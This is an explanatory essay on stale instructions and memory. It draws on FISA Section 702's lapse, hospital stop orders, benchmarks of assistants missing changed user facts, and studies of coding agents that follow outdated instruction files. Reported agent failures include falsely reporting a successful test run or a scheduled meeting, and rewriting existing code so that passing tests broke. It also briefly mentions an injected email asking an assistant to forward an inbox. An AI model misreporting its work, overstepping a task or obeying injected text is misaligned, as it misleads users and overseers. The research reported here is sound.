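Most of these problems appear in the recent history of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a US law enacted in 2008. It let intelligence agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages between those foreigners and Americans, and critics want them to get a warrant before searching for an American's messages.

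A deadline can lead to substantial revision. Congress made 56 changes when it renewed the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). Two years later, supporters and critics still disagreed about what the figures showed. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes the next deadline as an opportunity for Congress to oversee the programme more actively.

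That spring, Congress first moved the law's expiry date from 20 to 30 April, as CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reported. The House then passed a three-year renewal with an unrelated provision permanently banning a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. The renewal failed in the Senate, according to Schmad's *Trump signs stopgap FISA extension after Senate blocks long-term renewal* (2026). Congress instead extended the law for another six weeks, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) gives the House vote as 261–111.

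By June the dispute was also about who would run the intelligence agencies. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead them temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. On 11 June the House voted on a bill that, according to the Congressional Record, would have moved Section 702's expiry date to 2 July. The bill needed a two-thirds majority and failed, 198 to 218 (DeCamp, 2026, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*). Senate Democrats blocked another short extension the same day, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

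Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and a court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk.

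The law was still lapsed in November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), collection can continue until 17 March 2027 despite the lapse. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the law, told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close.

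The deadline evidently gave critics extra influence. But Congress never decided it no longer wanted Section 702, and the law might well have survived June if Trump had picked somebody else. A lapse is therefore weak evidence of what the people in charge want. If Bridget's grocery permission runs out while she is on holiday, her assistant shouldn't record that she has changed her mind.

### Automatic stop orders in hospitals

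Hospitals use much shorter periods. An *automatic stop order* ends a treatment after a set time unless a clinician renews it. US rules require hospitals that take Medicare patients to have one for any drug order that gives neither a duration nor a number of doses. The medical staff set the period in advance.

Oliver, Quinn and colleagues (2025) write in *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment* that such an order is meant to make the doctor reconsider the treatment when the time is up. The doctor should then consider whether to stop the antibiotic, switch to a narrower or stronger one, or move the patient to tablets. New test results may have arrived by then to inform the decision.

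The best trial concerns urinary catheters, which staff often leave in after the patient no longer needs them. Loeb and colleagues (2008), in *Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 692 patients at three Ontario hospitals to usual care or to a stop order, a prewritten instruction to remove the catheter unless one of a list of accepted reasons applied.

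| Outcome | Stop order | Usual care | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of unnecessary catheter use | – | – | 1.69 fewer (1.23 to 2.15) |
| Total days of catheter use | – | – | 1.34 fewer (0.64 to 2.05) |
| Urinary tract infections | 19.0% | 20.2% | Relative risk 0.94 (0.66 to 1.33) |
| Catheter put back in | 8.6% | 7.0% | Relative risk 1.23 (0.72 to 2.11) |

The stop orders clearly reduced unnecessary catheter use, but the trial found no clear effect on infections, the main reason to worry about catheters. Staff reinserted catheters slightly more often with stop orders, a difference that could be chance, although the confidence interval doesn't rule out a doubling. The catheter stayed in if a listed reason applied and came out if none did, so unlike with a sunset clause, nobody had to remember to renew it.

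The order sheet in *A pre and post intervention study to reduce unnecessary urinary catheter use* goes further by making reassessment depend on the reason for the catheter. Patients who need one for comfort at the end of life, or who had one long before admission, keep it without a deadline. If the reason is temporary, such as protecting a wound, staff reassess the patient after 48 hours. After removing a catheter, they monitor urine output for six hours in case the patient still needs it.

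Automatic stops can also interrupt treatment that a patient needs. Koppel and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a US teaching hospital where approvals for antibiotics generally lasted three days. Staff put renewal reminders in the paper charts, but doctors ordered drugs by computer and often didn't see them. When they missed one, the antibiotic stopped until somebody noticed. Most of the junior doctors surveyed had seen this happen. The study did not measure how many patients were harmed, but missed doses can let a serious infection get worse.

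Where an order could seriously harm the patient, US federal rules limit its length and often require more than a signature to renew it:

| Order | Limit | What renewal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint or seclusion for violent or self-destructive behaviour, adults | 4 hours | Renewals up to 24 hours in total, then a clinician must see the patient before writing a new order |
| The same, ages 9 to 17 | 2 hours | The same |
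| The same, under 9 | 1 hour | The same |
| As-needed psychotropic drugs in nursing homes | 14 days | The prescriber records a reason and a new duration |
| As-needed antipsychotics in nursing homes | 14 days | The prescriber evaluates the resident before each new order |

Hospitals must also end a restraint as early as possible, even if the order has hours left. The time limit is only a maximum, like the end date on an instruction that also ends when a specified event occurs.

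### Renewing an assistant's instructions

In Texas, an agency reports on itself, a separate staff checks the report, and legislators decide whether to keep the agency. Bridget should likewise be the one to decide whether to renew her assistant's permission to buy groceries, since an assistant that renewed its own permission to spend money would be like an agency voting to extend itself. The assistant can gather the evidence, but the purchase figures should come from the supermarket's records, not the assistant's memory.

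The request to renew should also let Bridget change the instruction. Texas sunset reviews have changed far more agencies than they have abolished, and if Bridget could only answer yes or no, she couldn't say that she wants a $40 limit. The AI could write, "I spent an average of $38 a week and you cancelled two orders. Should I renew the $60 limit, lower it, or go back to asking you first?"

The assistant can do some reviews without Bridget. If she has agreed that the meeting rule applies during nursery terms, the assistant can check the term dates and keep the rule in force, just as a nurse can leave a catheter in for a listed reason. A note about a nut allergy can have a review date without an end date. Texas similarly reviews its river authorities on a schedule, but doesn't abolish them if the legislature passes no bill to continue them.

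The assistant should also spread its reviews out, to avoid Alabama's overload and because people stop reading prompts they see too often. Texas, for example, plans to review an average of 22 of its 131 agencies every two years. If the assistant asked Bridget to renew a dozen permissions with one button just before she could complete an urgent order, she would agree to all of them to get the one she needed, which is also the problem with must-pass bills.

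Finally, an assistant needs a rule for tasks already under way when a permission ends. Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind up its business, and existing court orders stayed in effect after Section 702 expired. If Bridget's permission expires on Tuesday, the groceries her assistant ordered on Monday should still arrive. But a weekly order it scheduled for the following month should wait for her approval, or the permission would continue in practice long after its end date.

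## Noticing a change that the user never announced

Between reviews, a user may mention something without realising that it ends an old instruction. Suppose Bridget asks next August where to buy name labels for a school jumper. She doesn't mention nursery or meetings, but a friend who knew about her rule would guess that the nursery run was nearly over.

An *implicit change* is a later fact that makes a stored item stale without anyone saying so. *STALE*, a test from May 2026, gives the example of a user who lives in Seattle and later talks about signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. Both statements concern where the user lives, and the later one replaces the earlier one. In a *propagated change*, news about one thing makes a stored item about another thing stale. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball.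 The stored item is about commuting and the news is about health, so the assistant has to work out that the user can't cycle for now.

Bridget's name labels involve both kinds of change. They suggest that "her son attends nursery" will soon be untrue, which in turn affects her meeting rule. Inferring the first change from the labels takes common sense, but if the assistant recorded her reason for the rule, ordinary software can work out that the nursery change affects it.

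### A test with 400 hidden changes

*STALE* contains 400 scenarios, half of them propagated changes. Language models wrote most of the material. One wrote an everyday statement by a user, and another wrote a later statement that made the first untrue without openly contradicting it. The researchers reviewed the scenarios by hand and hid each pair of statements in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read). They dated the questions so that the new fact would still be true, for instance while the leg was still in a cast.

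Each scenario has three questions. For a user who used to enjoy a 10-mile ride to the office and now has a leg in a cast, they are roughly:

- **Asked outright:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **Loaded question:** Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route could they try tomorrow?
- **Practical request:** I have a meeting at the office tomorrow. What's the best way to get there?

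Each model received the full history with one question at a time, so its answer to one could not help it with the next. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human graders' 95.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. Qwen3.5-27B got 31.3% and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%.

| Model | Kind of change | Asked outright | Loaded question | Practical request |
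|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same subject | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same subject | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Propagated | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same subject | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Propagated | 9% | 2% | 17% |

When asked, Gemini usually said that the user had moved, but it went along with most questions that assumed the user hadn't. This may matter less in practice, because in the test these questions come from a third person who has missed the news. In real use they would come from the user, and a user who asks for a cycling route may well be cycling again. The practical requests are better evidence of how an assistant would behave, and Gemini failed 45% of those after a propagated change.

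Adding an existing memory system did not reliably help. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 8.7% alone and between 5.1% and 17.8% with the five existing systems the researchers tried. CUPMEM, the researchers' own design, reached 68%.

### Why finding the news is not enough

Failure to retrieve the new statement explains only some of these failures. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems, retrieved it for 77.5% of the outright and loaded questions and 67.8% of the practical requests. Even when it had the new statement, it failed 56% of the outright questions, 99% of the loaded ones and 79% of the practical requests.

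Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the news. It compared each new statement with the three most similar entries in memory, which included the old statement in 60.5% of cases. But it flagged only 3.3% of those old statements as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in memory. A later question about cycling then matched the old entry about cycling better than a remark about a cast. For the outright questions, the old statement ranked first in the search results 88% of the time and the new one only 5%.

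Better ranking would not fix everything, though. For practical requests, the old statement ranked first only about a quarter of the time, yet LightMem still failed most of them. *PACE* (2026), which tests requests that conflict with some less obvious fact about the user, also suggests this. GPT and Qwen models did worse on these requests than on ordinary ones, even when the researchers gave them the relevant facts. In *HabitusMem* (2026), two AI agents each answered ten questions about things the user had taken back. One agent got one right and the other got two, although the memory had marked the old statements as revoked.

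*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* reports that having a second model check each draft answer for outdated claims works poorly for practical requests, because the draft may rely on an old belief without stating it. For example, "Leave at eight and pack a clean shirt" is based on the user riding a bike, but it makes no claim about bikes that the checker could reject. Larger checking models helped only a little.

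### How old information wins inside the model

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied an easier task, in which the history states every change outright. Models still sometimes answered with an old value. In one experiment, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 mistakes were earlier values of the item it was asked about. Even when the model gave an old answer about a user's preferences, its internal activity still contained the current value. A simple classifier that read this activity assigned the current value an average probability of about 85%.

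The explanation involves *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier pieces of text it draws on. In the simplified model that Guo and colleagues analysed, the weight of each piece is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is a score for how well the piece matches the question and T is a constant. Suppose one current value with score s₁ competes with k old values that all have score s₀. The current value's share of the attention is then

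1 / (1 + k·e^(−(s₁ − s₀)/T))

With four old values and equal scores, the current value gets only a fifth of the attention. To get more than half, its score must exceed theirs by more than T·ln(k), where T is the softmax temperature and k is the number of old values. For four old values, that is about 1.4T. The old values can therefore receive more attention in total than the current one, even if none of them matches the question better.

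Mentioning outdated information can make a model more likely to use it, even when the text says it is outdated. Guo and colleagues took a remark saying that a preference was no longer current and moved it closer to the question. Qwen's share of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. A note such as "Bridget used to take her son to nursery" might therefore make a weak model more likely to act as if she still did.

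Stronger models made the same mistake with much more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state, such as which parcel was in a certain slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 18, although nine of Opus's failures were answers that hit the length limit. Both got all 40 right when given a summary of the current state instead. Few users have histories this complicated, but the result is a reason for memory features to keep an up-to-date summary rather than give the model a long history to sort out.

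### Six months of changing preferences

A broken leg rules out cycling, but few events show so clearly how a person's tastes have changed. *HorizonBench*, published in April 2026, tests whether models can infer changed preferences from events. Li and colleagues invented 360 users, each with a hidden profile of linked preferences. Over six simulated months, life events altered some of these preferences. The users mentioned the events in conversation but did not state their new preferences.

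One user, a restaurant owner, asks for support after a breakup and responds well to stories and imagery. Her restaurant then has a fire, she wins a national award, and she runs for city council. Her hidden profile changes from preferring stories to preferring step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the model must choose which of five replies suits her current preference. One of the other replies suits her old one.

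Li and colleagues put 4,245 such questions to 25 models, with histories averaging about 4,300 turns. Some questions concerned preferences that had stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the original one more than a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four wrong options. All 25 models exceeded that 25% rate.

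The researchers then varied the test to see what caused the errors. These are the averages across the 25 models:

| Version of the test | Correct, unchanged preferences | Correct, changed preferences | Wrong answers on changed preferences that chose the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified conversations | 28.9% | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| Recall over at most 14 days | 31.4% | 25.7% | 47.7% |
| User states preferences clearly | 29.0% | 27.2% | 49.7% |
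| User only hints at preferences | 28.6% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| Options easier to tell apart | 40.3% | 37.9% | 54.3% |

Shortening the period did not help with changed preferences, so the length of the history can't be the main reason for those errors. Li and colleagues also argue that models fall back on the original preference when they have fewer clues, since the last column rises from 49.7% with clear statements to 58.8% with hints. But the figure for unmodified conversations is lower than both, so something about rewriting the conversations, perhaps more emphasis on the original preferences, must also have affected the result.

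In the full test, models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty had nothing to do with change. Their tendency to choose the original preference is stronger evidence that they miss changes.

How Li and colleagues selected questions also lowered the scores. They kept a question only if all five models they tested it on got it wrong without the full history, which left about 9% of the questions. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also favoured questions where a model's default answer is wrong. The researchers attribute the scores below 20% to the option that matches the old preference. Yet GPT-5 scored only 15.4% on questions about unchanged preferences, which have no such option, so the selection is probably a larger cause. When they required only three of the five models to fail, Opus 4.5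 scored 73.7%.

### Scores from later in 2026

Results like these can become outdated quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less for 44% of the findings, and another 34% had weakened. Most of the findings in the first group were failures of ability, such as overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. Failing to notice a change may turn out to be another failure of ability that fades in newer models.

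*TRACE* (September 2026) reports much higher scores on the propagated half of *STALE*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% in May. TRACE, a method for managing memory, scored 90% to 91% with a Gemini model on two groups that make up 128 of the 200 scenarios. A simpler method that the paper calls Static scored 70% to 78%. On loaded questions, TRACE scored 91% to 92%, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The set-ups differ, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the memory method, but it does suggest that the worst scores from May were avoidable.

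Progress on *HorizonBench* is harder to judge. In *CAPTURE* (2026), also from September, a method that favours recent memories scored 0.79 on "belief revision accuracy", and the paper's own system 0.78. This seems to be a different measure from the share of questions answered correctly, so these scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 52.8%.

### Invented users and multiple choice

Both tests use invented users because nobody can see exactly when a real person's preference changed, but the invented users' lives are unrealistically simple. Each scenario in *STALE* has one hidden change, and the surrounding conversations come from another dataset, so they don't read like one person's life. Real users change gradually, change several things at once and sometimes change back. An assistant might do worse with real users because the clues are fainter, or better because there are more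 of them.

Researchers are starting to collect evidence from real people. *CAPTURE* includes a study of 40 participants who talked to an assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks, although a life event may not occur in so short a time. *JARVIS-Bench* (November 2026) uses records of real users' days and their own reports of their mood and when they wanted help. Its four tasks cover what users prefer, when to help, how users feel and whether a preference carries over to another part of life, but none tests whether an assistant notices that a preference has changed.

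Multiple choice can also hide how often a model gives an outdated preference, the error that matters most here. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about changing preferences and found nearly the same accuracy with and without answer options. But when the model answered in its own words, 82.1% of its failures gave an old preference, compared with 29.4% when it chose from a list. *HorizonBench* is entirely multiple choice, so it may understate how often models would return to the original preference in conversation. This objection doesn't apply to *STALE*, where models write their own answers.

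### Whether an event settles what the user wants

The most serious objection is that the intended answer may be wrong. In one propagated change in *STALE*, a user who had got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday in Arizona, and the assistant would then be wrong to drop the Portland address.

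*HabitusMem* has a similar problem in a test case about tea. A user says they have got into jasmine tea, later buys more, and then asks what to pick up for themselves at the weekend. The intended answer is to suggest jasmine tea again if the later purchase was for the user, but something completely new if it was a birthday present for their sister. Across ten pairs of this kind, Qwen never gave the intended answer to the gift version and DeepSeek gave it once. The models' answers seem defensible, because buying tea for a sister doesn't mean the user has stopped liking it.

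People also disagree with the intended answers in *HorizonBench*. During development, the majority vote of three human annotators matched the answer key on only 56% to 64% of questions. Li and colleagues then improved the questions, but the restaurant owner's case shows how hard they can be. The "correct" reply is meant to reflect her new liking for step-by-step plans, but it tells her to picture the Liberty Bell and gives her a seven-second mantra, which is closer to the imagery she originally liked.

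False alarms also matter because many preferences last for years. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of people still agreed with their old instructions to an AI about 22 months later. Suppose 8% of 1,000 preferences have changed, and an assistant detects 90% of the changes but wrongly flags 10% of the preferences that haven't changed. It would flag 72 of the 80 changed preferences and 92 of the 920 unchanged ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

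Every scenario in *STALE* contains a change, so it can't show whether a model also doubts facts that still hold. A model passes the direct question if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold, so a model that doubted everything would pass every time. A fair test also needs cases where the assistant should carry on as before.

Even a clear event may suspend an instruction only temporarily. A user who breaks a leg stops cycling to work, but an assistant that deleted the cycling commute from its memory would be wrong again a few months later, once the leg has healed.

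### Testing an assistant at home

A user can run a small version of these tests in an evening or two. It is best to use a spare account or delete the test memories afterwards, because an assistant may store a made-up fact as real, as happened with Grush's pretend investment.

1. Choose a fact or instruction and write two later remarks about it. One should make it stale without mentioning it, and the other should sound similar but change nothing. For "I cycle to work every day", the remarks could be "my leg cast has to stay on for six more weeks" and "my brother's leg cast has to stay on for six more weeks".
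2. Tell the assistant the original fact in one conversation. Have several conversations about other subjects, then make the first remark in a new one.
3. Ask the three questions below, each in its own conversation so that one answer can't give away the next. Let the assistant answer in its own words.
4. Delete the test memories and chats, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the other remark.

| Question | Good answer if the user has the cast | Good answer if the brother has it |
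|---|---|---|
| Do I still cycle to work? | Probably not until the cast comes off | Yes, as far as the assistant knows |
| Can you suggest a new cycling route to work for tomorrow? | Mentions the cast before suggesting anything | Suggests a route |
| How should I get to the office tomorrow? | Suggests a bus, a taxi or a lift | Includes cycling |

5. Count a question as passed only if both answers are good. An assistant that never notices changes will fail with the user's cast, and one that sees changes everywhere will fail with the brother's.
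6. After a failure, look at the saved memories or the summary, if the assistant shows them. If the cast is missing, the assistant may not have stored the news. If both the cast and the daily ride are there with nothing to connect them, it stored the news without updating the old item. If the memory says that the user can't cycle for now, the assistant had the right information and didn't use it.
7. Try about ten different facts, including some that matter to the user, such as a work schedule or a spending permission. With ten facts, one failure moves the score for each question by ten percentage points, so small differences between assistants mean little.
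8. Write down the date and the name of the model next to the score, and run the test again after a major update.

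## Coding agents that follow outdated instruction files

Outdated instructions are easier to study in software than in tests with invented users, because researchers can check them against the current code. If an instruction file tells a coding agent to run the tests in a certain folder, anyone can check whether that folder exists. Researchers can also give an agent the same task with that line left outdated, corrected or deleted, and compare the results. Tests with invented users depend on the researchers' view of what the user now wants, and people sometimes disagree with it.

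Instruction files go out of date even in large, active projects. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give two examples from this year. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, but an instruction file still listed version 18 for another 13 days. In the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, an instruction to update a document stayed in a file for 24 days after the document was gone.

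### How common outdated files are

Xu and Wu cite two figures to show how common the problem is, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. A checker flagged outdated references in 23.0% of 356 public repositories, and 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories never changed after they were created.

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) used a checker to find outdated references in instruction files. It flagged names of functions, files and other code elements that were in the code when the instruction file first appeared but are no longer there. The 82 affected repositories typically had one flagged reference each, and the checker flagged only 1.27% of all references. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flags and found that 32 were genuine. The checker also missed outdated references that had become valid only after the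 file's first version, so the true share of affected repositories could be higher or lower than 23.0%.

The second figure, 73.8%, comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It is a share of instruction files, and only about 200 of the 441 repositories had any. The study covered 14 months, so some files were probably only weeks old when it ended. A file that nobody has edited may also still be accurate. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers actively maintain instruction files, which makes neglect look less widespread than the 73.8% figure does.

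In a larger study, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, and that slightly more than half of these had been wrong from the start. Mentions that were correct when written went stale at about 1% a month, which is a λ of about 0.12 a year, similar to that of a home address. A file with nine such mentions, the median, would have about one go stale each year. This estimate is rough because the researchers could follow most mentions for less than two months.

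Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale mentions, usually in the same update that moved the code. The other 39% were still uncorrected when the study ended, typically about two months after they went stale.

Old instructions may survive because nobody remembers what they were for. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If people mainly deleted instructions that had gone out of date, older ones should be more likely to be deleted. Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason.

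Chakrabarti also had an AI maintain a set of instructions for 51 rounds. When the AI had no notes on why it had added each instruction, the set grew to about three times the necessary size. When it had notes, the set ended within 2% of the necessary size and worked equally well.

### Agents that notice the conflict and follow the file

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the working code around it. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. The researchers also found that a bad standard did more harm than having none. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions with a good standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with a standard that demanded worse practices, such as imprecise arithmetic for money.

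Xu and Wu tested whether agents notice the conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. In some, for example, the file asked for progress messages with "print", a basic command that displays text, while the code used the more configurable "logging". Other projects reversed the two, so an agent's own preference couldn't explain the overall result. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without, for 320 runs in total.

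Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two runs. In 20 runs, Codex changed the existing code to match the file, which broke previously passing tests in 17 of them.

The extra sentence told the agents to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting old code.

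### Why the file outranks the code

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message. According to Xu and Wu, Claude Code adds a note that the model must follow these instructions exactly. The code arrives as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file.

Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output because strangers can write some of the text that tools return. Bridget's assistant, for instance, should not obey an email that tells it to forward her inbox to the sender. OpenAI reports that training models to rank instructions by how much they should trust the source makes them more resistant to such attacks. But the same ranking puts an outdated line in an instruction file above the code it once described, because the agent reads that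 code as tool output.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The extra sentence addressed this conflict directly, so the agents might have obeyed it whatever the cause of their original behaviour. A more direct test would move the stale line to an ordinary document that agents open with a tool. If Xu and Wu are right, agents should then follow the code much more often.

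### When the code is what should change

In some projects, an agent would be right to follow the file. A team that has just decided to replace "logging" with "print" would also have a file that asks for "print" and code that still uses "logging". Xu and Wu intended the file to be the outdated source, but an agent that sees only the file and the code can't tell which one is outdated.

Ghimire and Damian found that such plans are common. They examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. Existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. One project told agents not to use MUI, a design library the team was removing, while the code still imported it in 132 places. That number later fell to 74. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might have seen the remaining imports and added another.

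Version control records when each line changed, which can help show whether the instruction or the code is out of date. If the team switched to "logging" after the instruction about "print" was written, the instruction is probably stale. If the instruction is newer than the code, it more likely describes a planned change. For 26 of the 33 broken rules, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Telling agents to check the dates first would therefore be safer than telling them always to follow the code.

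### Extra work that success rates miss

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real stale lines from open-source projects. One gave a command for running tests, one the location of some code, and one the steps for adding a component. In each case the code had moved, but the line still named the old place. In 732 runs, two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, fixed 22 small bugs with the line left stale, deleted or corrected.

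| Measure | Stale | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that used the old place: test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that used the old place: steps for a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that used the old place: code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Sonnet's tool calls per task: test command | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.8 |

The stale code location had no effect because none of the bug fixes required the file it named. In the test-command project, agents needed to run tests after every fix, so they nearly always encountered the stale command.

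The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. In four of the eight test-command tasks, Sonnet produced identical code in all 15 runs. An evaluation of only the finished code would therefore miss any effect of the stale line. But Sonnet made about two more tool calls with the stale command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. That result is tentative because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers could not detect a difference in the other cases. Two extra calls matter little in one session, but an agent may repeat them in every session until somebody corrects the line.

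The stale command also made some failed checks look successful. Its folder no longer existed, so it returned an error without running any tests. But the agents had passed its output to a second command that shortens long text, and because that command worked, Claude Code reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet always ran real tests afterward, but an agent that stopped at the first apparent success would deliver an untested fix.

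No agent repaired an instruction file in the 732 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an old location, only 21 ended with a reply that mentioned the problem, and none of those replies suggested correcting the line. The user had asked only for a bug fix and might not want an agent to edit its own instructions uninvited, but the agent could have proposed a one-line change for the user to approve.

Correcting an outdated line worked better than deleting it. After a deletion, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the project's structure, and Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests. Mohammadi and colleagues found the same order for coding standards: a correct standard worked best, then no standard, then a bad one. Deletion therefore makes sense mainly when nobody knows what the line should now say.

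Deleting a whole instruction file is harder to justify. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied projects that adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. After adoption, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% in projects with no AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. Careful teams may be more likely to write such files, so the files may not explain the whole difference.

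### Agents misled by their own experience

An agent can also follow an outdated practice that no one gave it as an instruction. In *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents completed a task such as scheduling a meeting, and the researchers then changed one detail of the tool without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The current tool definition listed "guests", but an experienced agent still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request and ignored the unknown field. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the event, but the event had no participants.

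In tests of six models, the documentation for some tasks didn't say what a value meant, such as whether 1 or 4 was the highest priority. Agents with no experience of the tool succeeded 63% of the time, often because their default guess was right. Agents with experience of the current version always succeeded, but those with experience of the old version succeeded 23% of the time.

Complete documentation didn't solve the problem, because experienced agents consulted it before acting in at most 6% of runs. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49% of these tasks, compared with 88% to 100% for agents with no experience. In a related set of tasks, more practice lowered the success rate from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

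Telling agents about the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back what the tool had stored and correct any mistake raised it to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. Tasks done this way took more than twice as many model calls as tasks done with current experience. Reading back works even if the agent has no reason to doubt its memory, because the stored result shows the mistake. Every change in the experiment was silent, though, and agents would probably do better with tools that reject outdated requests.

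### Rules and descriptions phrased as rules

Instruction files mix rules with descriptions of the code, and the two need different checks. Xu and Wu give "Run the tests before you commit" as an example of a rule. "Use print for progress messages" is also phrased as a command, but it may only describe what the code did when somebody wrote the line. If the code changes, the description becomes false but still reads as an order.

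To tell a description from a rule, it helps to ask whether the line or the code should change when they disagree. A description should be updated to match the code, whereas a rule requires changing the code or the behaviour, so a violation isn't evidence that the rule has lapsed. A rule to run the tests still applies after programmers skip them, and agents also sometimes break rules that are still in force.

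| Line | What it is | What the agent should check |
|---|---|---|
| "API handlers live in src/api/handlers/" | Description | Whether the folder exists and contains the handlers |
| "Use print for progress messages" | Probably a description | What the code uses, and whether the line or the code is newer |
| "Test with pytest tests/ifds" | Rule and description | Whether the folder exists and any tests ran |
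| "Do not import MUI; we are removing it" | Rule for new code | Whether the team still plans to remove MUI |
| "Run the tests before you commit" | Rule | Whether the team has withdrawn it |

The third line is a version of the stale test command that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied. When the folder moved, only the location of the tests became wrong. The agent should still run them, so deleting the whole line would also remove a rule that still applies.

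Software can check many descriptions automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has an audit command that looks for references to missing files and commands, then proposes edits for the user to approve. Another command suggests removing content that Claude can work out from the code, such as folder layouts, while keeping reasons and unusual conventions. Content left out of the file can't go stale there, but the agent has to do extra work to look it up each time, as it did in Sonnet's runs without the test command.

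Bridget's instruction has the same two parts. "Decline meetings before 10" is a rule, and "I take my son to nursery" is a description that her assistant can check against the nursery's emails. Her calendar is much weaker evidence of whether she still wants the rule. If she accepts a 9:30 meeting herself, she may no longer want the rule, or someone else may be doing the nursery run that day.

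## Assistants and feeds after a death, a breakup or a lost pregnancy

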